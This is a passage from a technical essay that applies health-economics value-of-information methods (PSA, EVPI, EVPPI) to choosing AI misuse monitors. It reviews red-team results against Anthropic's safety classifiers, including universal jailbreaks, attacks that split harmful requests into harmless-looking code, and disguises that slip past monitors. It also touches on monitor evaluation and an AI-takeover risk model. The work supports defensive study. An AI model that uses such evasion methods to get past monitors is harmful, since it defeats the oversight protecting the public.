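Some people object that putting a price on a catastrophe hides a moral choice in a technical calculation. Once deaths and blocked requests are in the same unit, enough blocked requests can outweigh a death. The people at risk usually have no say in the exchange rate, and someone who sees only the final net benefit may not realise one was used. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues count casualties without converting them to dollars, because the conversion would add another contestable assumption.

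Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, as did the weights behind the Gemini probes. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, it said that misuse could be catastrophic but didn't give a dollar figure. It still had to decide how many harmless requests to block. But having to make this judgment doesn't show that any particular judgment is right, or that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a death.

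A developer can partly address the objection by counting deaths separately and reporting the dollar values per death prevented at which the best option changes. If each miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone and causes no other harm, having no monitor is best when preventing a death is valued below about $1.2 million. Light is best between $1.2 million and $21 million, and Strict is best above that. A regulator or company board can then debate which range is right without agreeing on an exact figure. This helps less with an event that could kill millions of people, because the expected number of deaths depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

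## Simulating the uncertainty and reading the result

The developer now has a range or a distribution for each uncertain input. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) runs all of these through the net-benefit formula together, which gives a distribution of net benefits for each configuration. The developer then chooses the configuration with the highest mean net benefit.

### The procedure

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain input. Health economists often use beta distributions for rates and gamma distributions for costs, as in *Socazolimab combined with carboplatin and etoposide as first-line treatment*, a study of a lung cancer drug.
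2. State which inputs depend on each other, and how.
3. Draw one value for every input at the same time.
4. Calculate the net benefit of every configuration, including no monitor, from that one set of values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times and average each configuration's net benefits.

*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* writes the value of the best choice as

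max*d* E[NB*d*(*θ*)],

where *θ* is the full set of inputs and NB*d*(*θ*) is the net benefit of option *d* when the inputs have those values. The analyst averages first and then picks the largest average.

Using the same draw for every configuration matters because otherwise one monitor could look better just because it happened to get more draws with costly misses. With separate draws for Light and Strict, the developer would need about 12 times as many draws to measure the difference equally well.

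The lung cancer study used 1,000 draws. That would be too few here, because the true difference between Light and Strict is only $3,000, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about $4,100 either way. The wrong monitor would come out ahead in about 7% of simulations. With 5,000 draws, the margin falls to about $1,800.

### Light and Strict in eight states

The example has three inputs with two equally likely values each, which gives eight equally likely states. The developer can calculate all eight, so no random draws are needed.

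| Harmful sessions per million | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Light | Strict | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,000 | $5 | $7,500 | −$27,000 | Light |
| 5 | $4,000 | $15 | $2,500 | −$77,000 | Light |
| 15 | $4,000 | $5 | $31,500 | $9,000 | Light |
| 15 | $4,000 | $15 | $26,500 | −$41,000 | Light |
| 5 | $36,000 | $5 | $103,500 | $117,000 | Strict |
| 5 | $36,000 | $15 | $98,500 | $67,000 | Light |
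| 15 | $36,000 | $5 | $319,500 | $441,000 | Strict |
| 15 | $36,000 | $15 | $314,500 | $391,000 | Strict |
| **Mean** | | | **$113,000** | **$110,000** | **Light** |

Light is best in five states and Strict in three, but their means are only $3,000 apart because Strict has the larger average advantage in the states where it is better, $70,500 compared with $47,100 for Light.

### When average inputs give the wrong answer

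The means in the table match the ones from average inputs only because the three inputs are independent. In general,

average of (*N* × *L*) = average *N* × average *L* + covariance of *N* and *L*.

The covariance is negative if harm tends to be more severe when it is rarer, which is plausible for many harms. Suppose the developer is equally likely to face 5 harmful sessions at $36,000 each or 15 at $4,000 each. The average inputs are the same as before, but the expected loss without a monitor falls from $200,000 to $120,000. Light is then worth $65,000 and Strict $38,000, so Light's advantage grows from $3,000 to $27,000. In a simulation, the developer could first draw the type of attacker, then the number of sessions and the cost of a miss from ranges for that type.

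The catch rate can also depend on the cost of a miss, since skilled attackers may do more damage and be better at evading monitors. If Light catches 80% of harmful sessions when a miss costs $4,000 but only 40% when it costs $36,000, its average catch rate is still 60%, but it averts an expected $88,000 instead of $120,000.

An early use of PSA in AI risk led to a dispute about this. In 2022, a health economist applied it to philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control only if every step happens. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation drew a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, because a single low answer makes the product low. The economist's headline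 estimate, a geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was about 9.6%.

Critics objected that the simulation treated each person's answers as independent of one another. Suppose one person gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average risk of 47%, but mixing them at random gives 2.6%. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. The economist acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to correlation but thought the general pattern would still hold.

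Others objected to the geometric mean. If a coin toss decides whether a risk is 1% or 49%, the overall chance of harm is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The economist replied that the shape of the distribution mattered more than either average. The shape does matter for deciding what to investigate next, but a developer choosing a monitor today needs the ordinary mean, because expected losses depend on it.

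### Why the likeliest winner may be the wrong choice

Light has both the higher mean and the better chance of being best. But if Strict cost $15,000 to run instead of $20,000, its mean would rise to $115,000, $2,000 more than Light's, although it would still be best in only three of the eight states. A developer who chose the monitor most likely to be best would then pick Light and get $2,000 less per million sessions, on average, than with Strict.

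The probability that an option is best ignores how much it wins or loses by. A developer who couldn't survive a very large loss might reasonably give the worst outcomes extra weight. The right way to do that is to put a higher value on those losses, not to choose the option most likely to be best.

Health economists nevertheless often report this probability, using a graph called a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* explains that decision-makers seldom state the most they would pay for a health gain, so the analyst calculates the probability for a range of prices. *Cost-effectiveness of switching to S-1 after fluoropyrimidine-induced hand-foot syndrome or cardiovascular toxicity*, a study of bowel cancer treatment, calculates the share of simulation runs in which each strategy is the most cost-effective. When a year in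 full health is valued at nothing, the cheapest strategy is the most likely to be cost-effective. For patients on one of the drug combinations, other strategies become more likely to be the most cost-effective at about €60,000 per year in full health.

For monitors, the cost of a miss can take the place of this price, because it is partly a value judgement. At each cost, the other two inputs leave four equally likely states:

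| Cost of a miss | No monitor is best | Light is best | Strict is best | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | 25% | 0% | No monitor |
| $2,000 | 25% | 75% | 0% | Light |
| $10,000 | 0% | 75% | 25% | Light |
| $20,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | Light |
| $25,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | Strict |
| $30,000 | 0% | 25% | 75% | Strict |
| $60,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Strict |

Light and Strict are equally likely to be best at any cost between $19,000 and $27,000. The better choice changes from Light to Strict at $21,000, but the curves don't show this. A useful graph would therefore also mark which option has the highest mean at each cost.

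With more than two options, the acceptability curve gives only the chance that each one ranks first, so Epstein (2019), in *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve*, suggests reporting each option's chance of taking every rank. In the eight states, Light is never the worst of the three, while Strict is the worst in three states because it does more harm than good. A cautious developer would want to know that before choosing between two options with almost equal means.

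### How one-way charts mislead

A one-way analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their averages. Analysts usually plot the results as a tornado diagram, with one bar per input and the longest at the top. *Management of Primary Spontaneous Pneumothorax in the Emergency Department*, a study of treatments for collapsed lungs, uses the bars to show changes in net benefit and describes inputs with longer bars as having more influence on the conclusions.

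That reading would mislead the developer here:

| Input | Range | Light's net benefit | Strict's lead over Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | $4,000 to $36,000 | $17,000 to $209,000 | −$51,000 to $45,000 |
| Harmful sessions per million | 5 to 15 | $53,000 to $173,000 | −$33,000 to $27,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $5 to $15 | $115,500 to $110,500 | $19,500 to −$25,500 |

Either the base rate or the cost of a false alarm can reverse the choice between Light and Strict, but a chart of Light alone would make false alarms look unimportant. The base rate changes Light's net benefit by $120,000, while the cost of a false alarm changes it by only $5,000. Light raises few false alarms, so their cost hardly affects it, but Strict raises ten times as many. An input that changed both monitors' net benefits by the same amount would not affect the choice, however long its bar on the chart.

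A chart of the difference between options avoids this problem. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* uses one to check whether any input could make an expensive drug worthwhile. None could, because the drug's net benefit stayed more than about $800,000 below the alternative's across every input's range.

Even this chart keeps the other inputs at their averages, so it can't show how inputs act in combination. In the eight states, for example, the cost of a false alarm changes the winner only when harmful sessions are rare and misses are expensive. EVPPI ranks the inputs better because it accounts for such combinations. The length of each bar also depends on the range chosen for that input. The lung cancer study varied its inputs by 20% either way in its one-way analysis. If a developer did the same with a base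 rate that could be wrong by a factor of five, the base rate's bar would be much too short.

*StepShield* has a one-way analysis of a different quantity, the saving from filtering steps before they reach the language-model judge. As the share of agent sessions that go wrong rises from 1% to 20%, the saving falls only from 74.9% to 73.1%. This is useful for budgeting, but the analysis leaves out the costs of misses and false alarms, so it can't show whether the filter is worth using.

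The paper's own test results suggest that these costs would matter far more. On 216 sessions held out from development, the judge alone caught 95.4% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of good ones. With the filter in front, the system caught 75.9% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 44.4% of good ones. For every 1,000 sessions of average length (about 13 steps), the filter saves less than $3. It also adds about 384 false alarms and 2 misses if 1% of sessions are bad, or about 310 false alarms and 39 misses if 20% are. The saving would be worthwhile only if a false alarm cost less than a cent.

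On a larger test set, the filtered system wrongly flagged 25.8% of good sessions, compared with 36.4% for the judge. *StepShield* attributes the lower rate to overlap between the larger set and the material used to develop the filter's rules, so the smaller set is probably the better guide. A full PSA would include the uncertainty about which set resembles real traffic.

### How sure is the ranking of Anthropic's classifiers?

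PSA can also show how confident to be in a published ranking. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, and the production-grade one had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate was based on a single finding.

The gamma version of the Jeffreys prior (a shape of ½ and no earlier queries) gives a posterior mean of (*K* + ½) / *N* after *K* findings in *N* queries. Sampling from all four posteriors together shows how likely each system is to have the lowest true rate.

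| System | Findings | Queries | Mean per million | 95% range | Chance of lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19.4 | 10.5 to 31.1 | Under 1% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 11.1 | 1.8 to 28.4 | 24% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9.7 | 3.4 to 19.3 | 21% |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 7.6 | 0.5 to 23.6 | 55% |

The production-grade system has about a 92% chance of having a lower rate than the last generation, but only a 67% chance of having a lower rate than the cascade. With a uniform prior, the 67% drops to 58%. One more finding would have raised the production-grade system's mean to 12.6, the highest of the three newer systems. The exchange classifier has a higher mean than the cascade but also a slightly better chance of having the lowest rate, because its rate is more uncertain.

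These probabilities assume that all four systems faced equally difficult tests. For the cascade and the production-grade system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with marking guides, which improved their submissions. It also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some. The samples probably made serious vulnerabilities easier to find, but the effect of the other changes is unclear. If such differences could make the production-grade system's rate wrong by a factor of five in either direction, its chance of beating the last generation falls from 92% to about 84%.

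The counts also leave out some attacks. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, meaning attack strategies that work on most questions in a subject. However, finding them took automated tools and a lot of effort.

A developer should judge the production-grade system by its expected net benefit rather than reject it for having only a 67% chance of beating the cascade. The expected net benefit also depends on the system's lower computing cost and its extra refusals.

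### When the formula itself may be wrong

The analysis so far treats the net-benefit formula as correct and only its inputs as unknown. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the formula itself is right. Running more draws doesn't reduce it, because every draw uses the same formula.

The formula assumes, for example, that a monitor's catch rate stays constant, but attackers learn. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had looked robust until further testing turned up new kinds of attack, such as splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces of computer code. If the catch rate starts at *s*₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate *k* per session, its average over *T* sessions is

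*s*₀ × (1 − e^(−*kT*)) / (*kT*).

Suppose the catch rates of Light and Strict halve every 10 million sessions, and the developer will reconsider the choice after 20 million. Over that period, Light would catch 32% of harmful sessions on average and Strict 49%. At the average costs, Light would be worth about $58,000 per million sessions and Strict $27,000. Strict would become worse than no monitor after about 13.6 million sessions, so the developer should check Strict's catch rate well before then.

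The formula also assumes that a missed session does as much harm as it would with no monitor. It may do less, because attackers may have to disguise their requests to get past the monitor, which can make the model less useful to them. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. If missed sessions did half as much harm as unmonitored ones, Light would be worth $153,000 and Strict $120,000. Light's value rises more because it misses more sessions.

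To include such possibilities in a PSA, the developer gives each version of the formula a probability, then picks a version at random at the start of each draw. With equal chances of a constant and a falling catch rate, Light is worth about $85,000 and Strict $69,000. The probabilities are hard to justify, so the developer should also report the result for each version separately. Here, Light is better under all three versions, so the developer can choose it without deciding how probable each version is.

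Changing a model's structure can matter as much as changing its inputs. The economist who simulated AI catastrophe later revised the model so that other outcomes could happen before a catastrophe, including researchers solving the problem of controlling AI. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI then fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

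## Which unknowns could change the choice

The developer in the running example would choose Light, because its mean net benefit is $3,000 per million sessions higher than Strict's. That average gap is small, but Strict is better in three of the eight states, by $121,500 in one of them. EVPI measures what the developer loses on average by choosing before knowing the true state. EVPPI measures how much of that loss the developer could avoid by learning a particular input first.

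### The value of knowing everything

Suppose someone could tell the developer the true value of all three inputs before the choice. The developer would then pick the best configuration for that state, so the expected net benefit would be the average of the best result in each state. Without the information, the developer has to pick one configuration for all eight states. EVPI is the difference between the two:

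EVPI = E[max*d* NB*d*(*θ*)] − max*d* E[NB*d*(*θ*)].

The notation is the same as for the PSA, and E is the average over all states or draws. Both terms use the same numbers but differ in whether the developer picks before or after averaging.

| Harmful sessions per million | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Best option | Its net benefit | Loss from having chosen Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
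| 5 | $4,000 | $5 | Light | $7,500 | $0 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $15 | Light | $2,500 | $0 |
| 15 | $4,000 | $5 | Light | $31,500 | $0 |
| 15 | $4,000 | $15 | Light | $26,500 | $0 |
| 5 | $36,000 | $5 | Strict | $117,000 | $13,500 |
| 5 | $36,000 | $15 | Light | $98,500 | $0 |
| 15 | $36,000 | $5 | Strict | $441,000 | $121,500 |
| 15 | $36,000 | $15 | Strict | $391,000 | $76,500 |
| **Mean** | | | | **$139,438** | **$26,438** |

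With perfect information, the developer could expect $139,438 per million sessions. Light alone gives $113,000, so the EVPI is $26,438.

The last column gives the same answer by another route. It shows Light's regret, the net benefit lost by choosing Light instead of the option that turns out best. If *d*\* is the current best choice, then

EVPI = E[max*d* NB*d*(*θ*) − NB*d*\*(*θ*)],

because averaging a difference is the same as taking the difference of the averages. EVPI is therefore the expected regret of the current best option. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain it in a similar way: information has value only if it changes the decision, and the gain is zero in every case where it doesn't. Strict's average regret is $29,438, exactly $3,000 more than Light's, so choosing the highest mean net benefit is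 the same as choosing the lowest expected regret.

Regret is never negative, because Light is one of the options in each state. EVPI can't be negative either, because a developer who gets free information can always ignore it and keep Light. This holds for someone who maximises expected net benefit under one probability distribution, but not for every decision-maker. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people who don't maximise expected utility may prefer to avoid information.

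About 94% of the EVPI comes from the two states in which harmful sessions are both common and expensive, so the developer's main concern is having a weak monitor in those states. Light's regret doesn't include the cost of Strict's false alarms in safe states.

### The value of knowing one input

Nobody can sell the developer perfect information about everything. A study might settle the base rate but leave the cost of a miss as uncertain as before. If *φ* is the input, or group of inputs, that the developer would learn, then

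EVPPI(*φ*) = E*φ*[max*d* E(NB*d*(*θ*) | *φ*)] − max*d* E[NB*d*(*θ*)].

To calculate the value of learning *φ*, the developer fixes *φ* at one possible value, averages each configuration's net benefit over everything still unknown, and records the highest average. The developer repeats this for every possible value of *φ*, averages the recorded results, and subtracts the expected net benefit of the best choice today.

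| What the developer learns | Light | Strict | New choice | Gain over keeping Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs $4,000 | $17,000 | −$34,000 | Light | $0 |
| A miss costs $36,000 | $209,000 | $254,000 | Strict | $45,000 |
| 5 sessions per million are harmful | $53,000 | $20,000 | Light | $0 |
| 15 sessions per million are harmful | $173,000 | $200,000 | Strict | $27,000 |
| A false alarm costs $5 | $115,500 | $135,000 | Strict | $19,500 |
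| A false alarm costs $15 | $110,500 | $85,000 | Light | $0 |

Each input has a 50% chance of taking the value that favours Strict, so its EVPPI is half the gain in that row. The EVPPI is $22,500 for the cost of a miss, $13,500 for the base rate and $9,750 for the cost of a false alarm.

Learning only the cost of a miss would capture 85% of the EVPI, more than learning any other single input. But the cost of a miss is also the input developers are least able to measure, and the EVPPI doesn't subtract the cost of getting the information. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) describes EVPPI as an upper limit on the gain from a new study of the inputs in question. A study of the base rate, however large, therefore can't be worth more than $13,500 per million sessions.

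Suppose the developer could choose only between Light and no monitor. Light's net benefit would still range from $53,000 to $173,000 depending on the base rate, and it would vary even more with the cost of a miss. But Light is better than no monitor in all eight states, so the EVPI would be zero and the developer could install Light without studying any of the unknowns first.

A narrow range can also make an input worthless. Suppose the two possible base rates are 10 − *w* and 10 + *w* harmful sessions per million. At the higher rate, Strict's lead over Light is

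$6,000 × *w* − $3,000,

and the EVPPI is half of that if it is positive. With *w* = 5, this gives the $13,500 in the example. With *w* below 0.5, the rate can't reach 10.5 per million, the point at which Strict overtakes Light, so there is no reason to measure it more precisely.

The EVPPI also depends on the shape of the base-rate distribution. It falls from $13,500 to about $10,500 when the two possible base rates are replaced with the gamma distribution used earlier, which has the same mean and standard deviation. Unlike the two-value distribution, the gamma distribution often puts the base rate close to 10.5 per million, where choosing the wrong monitor costs little.

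The example treats the monitors' error rates as known, but EVPPI can be calculated for them too. If Strict were equally likely to catch 80% or 100% of harmful sessions, learning which would be worth $8,500. If it were equally likely to raise 4,000 or 6,000 false alarms per million sessions, learning which would be worth $3,500. Learning any one of the three original unknowns would be worth more than either. These ranges are invented, and a developer who is much less certain of the catch rate could get the opposite ranking, but a developer can't assume that accuracy is the most useful thing to measure next.

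### Why the values do not add up

The three EVPPIs add up to $45,750, well above the EVPI of $26,438. The information in one input can make another redundant, as the results for two pairs of inputs show. Here the developer learns the base rate and the cost of a miss together:

| Harmful sessions per million | Cost of a miss | Light | Strict | New choice | Gain over keeping Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
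| 5 | $4,000 | $5,000 | −$52,000 | Light | $0 |
| 15 | $4,000 | $29,000 | −$16,000 | Light | $0 |
| 5 | $36,000 | $101,000 | $92,000 | Light | $0 |
| 15 | $36,000 | $317,000 | $416,000 | Strict | $99,000 |
| **Mean** | | | | | **$24,750** |

Learning both the cost of a miss and the base rate is worth $24,750, although their separate values add up to $36,000. Once the developer knows the cost of a miss, learning the base rate would add only $2,250.

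With the base rate and the cost of a false alarm, the overlap is complete:

| Harmful sessions per million | Cost of a false alarm | Light | Strict | New choice | Gain over keeping Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 | $55,500 | $45,000 | Light | $0 |
| 5 | $15 | $50,500 | −$5,000 | Light | $0 |
| 15 | $5 | $175,500 | $225,000 | Strict | $49,500 |
| 15 | $15 | $170,500 | $175,000 | Strict | $4,500 |
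| **Mean** | | | | | **$13,500** |

At either false-alarm cost, Light is better if 5 sessions per million are harmful, and Strict is better if 15 are. A developer who knows the base rate would therefore gain nothing from learning the cost of a false alarm, although that information is worth $9,750 to a developer who knows neither.

The full set of results is:

| What the developer learns | Value per million sessions |
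|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $9,750 |
| Base rate | $13,500 |
| Cost of a miss | $22,500 |
| Base rate and cost of a false alarm | $13,500 |
| Cost of a miss and cost of a false alarm | $22,500 |
| Base rate and cost of a miss | $24,750 |
| All three | $26,438 |

Learning the cost of a false alarm is also worth nothing to a developer who already knows only the cost of a miss. But it is worth $1,688 to one who knows both the cost of a miss and the base rate, because it settles the choice when harmful sessions are rare but expensive to miss. Its value can therefore rise or fall as the developer learns about the other inputs. This means a pie chart dividing the EVPI among the inputs would be misleading, and a developer who completes one study should recalculate the other EVPPIs before starting the next.

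Inputs can even be valuable together when each is worthless alone. This happens in the example if harm is more severe when it is rarer, so that the developer faces either 5 harmful sessions at $36,000 each or 15 at $4,000 each. The next table compares this case with the original and with the opposite case, in which harm is more expensive when it is more common.

| Base rate and cost of a miss | Best today | EVPPI, base rate | EVPPI, cost of a miss | EVPPI, cost of a false alarm | EVPI |
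|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Light | $13,500 | $22,500 | $9,750 | $26,438 |
| One high when the other is low | Light | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3,375 |
| Both high or both low | Strict | $28,500 | $28,500 | $750 | $28,500 |

In the middle row, the developer would switch to Strict only after learning both that harm is rare but expensive and that false alarms are cheap. That combination accounts for the whole EVPI, so a developer who checked the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that there was nothing worth learning.

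The value of measuring the base rate also depends on the assumed relationship between inputs. In the table, it ranges from zero to $28,500, even though each input has the same two equally likely values in every row. When inputs are correlated, measuring one also gives the developer information about the others. A developer who assumes independence for convenience may therefore measure the wrong input.

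It therefore makes sense to group inputs by the study that would measure them. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) does this for a hypothetical choice between two drugs, with an EVPI of £1,047 per patient. Perfect information about how many patients respond to each drug was worth £248. If the same trial also measured how much a response improved patients' quality of life, the value rose to £841. Long-term follow-up to measure how long responses last was worth £536. The £841 and £536 add up to more than the EVPI, so here too the values overlap.

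For an AI monitor, one natural group of inputs is everything that an audit of live sessions would reveal, such as the base rate and the number of false alarms. Another is the inputs that determine the cost of a miss, including the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Jackson and colleagues grouped inputs this way in a model of air pollution and strokes. They varied four inputs together because all four described one curve relating pollution to risk, so any study of the curve would inform all of them.

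### Estimating the values from a simulation

A realistic model has continuous distributions and perhaps dozens of inputs, so the developer can't list every state. The developer can still easily calculate EVPI from the PSA by taking the highest net benefit among the configurations in each draw, averaging these values across draws, and subtracting the highest average net benefit of any single configuration.

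EVPPI is harder to calculate, because the developer has to average over the other inputs separately for each value of *φ*. *Calculating Partial Expected Value Of Perfect Information Via Monte-Carlo Sampling Algorithms* (2007) explains that the two averages in the formula can't be merged, because the developer chooses the best option after taking the first and before taking the second.

The net-benefit formula for monitors only multiplies and adds its inputs. Strong and colleagues point out that for formulas of this kind, the inner average has an exact solution if the inputs are independent. The developer can calculate it by replacing the other inputs with their averages, as in the tables above. This shortcut fails when the inputs are correlated or when the formula contains something more complicated, such as a catch rate that decays at an unknown speed.

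The traditional general method for estimating an EVPPI is nested Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws values of *φ*. For each value, an inner loop draws the remaining inputs many times and averages the net benefits, which can be very slow. Strong and colleagues describe a typical health model that simulates patients one by one. A single EVPPI might need 1,000 outer draws, 1,000 inner draws per outer draw, and 10,000 simulated patients per inner draw, or 10 billion simulated patients in total.

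Nested simulation also overestimates EVPPI when the inner loop is short. Each inner average contains random error, and choosing the largest average tends to select a configuration whose error is in its favor. For an input that affects neither monitor, the true EVPPI is zero, but the developer's estimate would be about $7,000 per million sessions with 10 inner draws, about $1,400 with 100, and about $70 with 1,000. A developer who used short inner loops might therefore pay to study an irrelevant input.

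Strong and colleagues proposed using regression on the PSA draws instead. Each draw's net benefit equals the average net benefit at that value of *φ*, plus an error caused by the other inputs. The error averages zero, so a flexible curve fitted through the draws estimates the average that the inner loop would have calculated. The developer doesn't need to run the model again.

The steps are:

```
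start with the PSA table: one row per draw, containing
    every input and every configuration's net benefit

choose phi, the input or inputs to learn

for each configuration d except "no monitor":
    fit a flexible regression of net benefit of d on phi
    g[d] = the fitted value for each draw
g["no monitor"] = 0 for each draw

with_information    = mean over draws of the largest g in each draw
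without_information = largest of the means of g[d]

EVPPI = with_information - without_information
```

In the Light and Strict example, each input has only two values, so the regression averages the four states where the input is low and, separately, the four where it is high. This gives exactly the figures in the tables.

The last steps use the fitted values for both terms so that their errors partly cancel. This also ensures that the estimate isn't negative, since the average of the largest values can't be below the largest average.

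For the regression itself, Strong and colleagues tested two methods. A generalised additive model (GAM) fits a smooth curve for each input and adds the curves together. A Gaussian process is more flexible and assumes only that similar inputs give similar average net benefits. Their results for the £248 figure show how the GAM compares with nested simulation:

| Method | Model runs | Estimate | Standard error | Upward bias |
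|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner | 10,000 | £352 | £25 | £131 |
| Nested, 100 outer × 100 inner | 10,000 | £223 | £49 | £14 |
| Nested, 10 outer × 1,000 inner | 10,000 | £233 | £140 | £1 |
| Nested, 10,000 outer × 1,000 inner | 10 million | £244 | £4 | £1 |
| GAM regression | 10,000 | £235 | £16 | £2 |

With 10,000 runs, nested simulation had either a large bias or a large random error. Across the groups of inputs tested, it needed about 10 million runs to do roughly as well as regression did with 10,000. In a second, more complex example, 10 million runs of nested simulation took 1.8 hours, while the GAM took about a second.

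### Checking the estimate and choosing a method

The most likely mistake with a GAM is to leave out interactions. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the value of learning both the base rate and the cost of a miss. The simplest GAM adds a separate effect for each, but the net-benefit formula multiplies them. When harmful sessions are rare and misses are cheap, the regression would predict that Light loses $43,000, but it actually gains $5,000. The estimated value of learning both would be $33,250 instead of the correct $24,750.

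The developer could catch this error, because no group of inputs can be worth more than the EVPI of $26,438. But if the developer had dropped "no monitor" from the comparison because it is never the best option, the same regression would have given $22,500. That figure looks plausible, and it equals the value of learning the cost of a miss alone, so learning the base rate as well would appear to add nothing. Fitting a joint surface for inputs that interact solves the problem, and it takes one small change to the code that Strong and colleagues provide.

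A developer should also check that adding an input to a group never lowers the group's value, apart from small estimation errors. Plotting the regression's errors against its fitted values also helps. If the errors are mostly positive in one part of the plot and negative in another, the curve has the wrong shape. Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 draws to identify the shape reliably when estimating the value of learning several inputs together. They warn that no regression method is reliable in every case and advise comparing results from different methods.

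ISPOR's methods guide, *Value of Information Analytical Methods* by Rothery, Strong and colleagues, recommends choosing a method based on the features of the decision problem. For a monitor, the relevant features are the form of the formula, the number of inputs to learn together, the correlations between them, and the model's run time.

| Situation | Reasonable method |
|---|---|
| The formula multiplies and adds independent inputs | Use the averages of the other inputs |
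| The developer would learn up to about four inputs together | GAM with interactions |
| The developer would learn five or more inputs together | Gaussian process |
| The inputs to learn are numerous and highly correlated | Nested simulation, if the model is fast enough |

The division between four and five inputs follows the default settings of voi, a free R package, as *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes them. The limit exists because a GAM with interactions grows very quickly as inputs are added. If the curve for each input has five coefficients, a joint surface for six inputs has 15,625, which is more than the number of draws in most simulations. Gaussian processes avoid this problem, but they take about eight times as long when the number of draws doubles. The voi package also reports a standard error for each estimate.

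*Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* notes that nested simulation lets the analyst control the bias and precision, whereas the error from a regression is hard to determine. The paper also explores ways to reduce the number of runs, but this won't be necessary for most monitors because the net-benefit formula takes almost no time to calculate.

### Explaining the variance is not enough

Engineers and scientists often rank inputs by how much of the variance in a model's output they explain. If *Y* is the output, the share for an input *φ* is

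var(E[*Y* | *φ*]) / var(*Y*).

The numerator measures how much the average output changes as *φ* changes. Jackson and colleagues show that it is itself a kind of EVPPI for someone who wants to estimate *Y* and whose loss is the square of the error. A developer who only wanted to forecast next year's losses could use it.

It can mislead a developer who has to choose between configurations:

| Input | Share of variance in Light's net benefit | Share of variance in Strict's lead over Light | EVPPI |
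|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 60.9% | 53.8% | $22,500 |
| Base rate | 23.8% | 21.0% | $13,500 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 0.04% | 11.8% | $9,750 |

The rest of the variance comes from the interaction between the base rate and the cost of a miss. As in the one-way chart, the cost of a false alarm looks unimportant when the analysis covers only Light, but learning its true value would provide 37% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

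Analysing the variance of Strict's lead is better, but it still doesn't show whether the differences between the monitors are large enough to change the choice. If Strict cost $145,000 to run instead of $20,000, Light would be the best option in all eight states and every EVPPI would be zero, but the shares of variance would be the same as in the table, because adding a fixed cost doesn't change a variance.

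The decision analysts James Felli and Gordon Hazen made a related case for EVPPI in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998). They criticised measures then common in medicine that considered only how likely the decision was to change. Such measures can make a decision look much more sensitive than it is, because even a very likely change matters little if the two options are almost equally good. EVPPI combines the chance of a change with the gain from it.

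Learning any one of the three inputs has a 50% chance of changing the choice between Light and Strict, so a measure based on that probability would rank the inputs equally. But their EVPPIs differ by a factor of more than two, because the developer gains $45,000 by switching after learning that misses are expensive and only $19,500 by switching after learning that false alarms are cheap.

EVPPI has its own weakness because it depends on which options the developer compares. If the developer later considers a third monitor, an input whose EVPPI was zero may become important. Variance shares for a single monitor don't depend on the other options, so a developer who expects new options soon might reasonably look at both measures.

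### The medical counterpart

The closest medical equivalent concerns models that predict a patient's risk. A hospital that wants to use a model from elsewhere usually tests it first on a sample of its own patients. Because the sample is finite, the hospital may adopt the model when treating everyone would be better, or reject it when it would help. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) defined an EVPI for developing such models, as the expected gain from using correct predictions in place of the model's. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to testing an existing model in a new population.

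Their example was a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it with data on 17,796 patients outside the United States and tested it on a random sample of 500 American patients. They assumed that doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 2% more aggressively, which implies that failing to predict one death is as bad as giving 49 unnecessary treatments.

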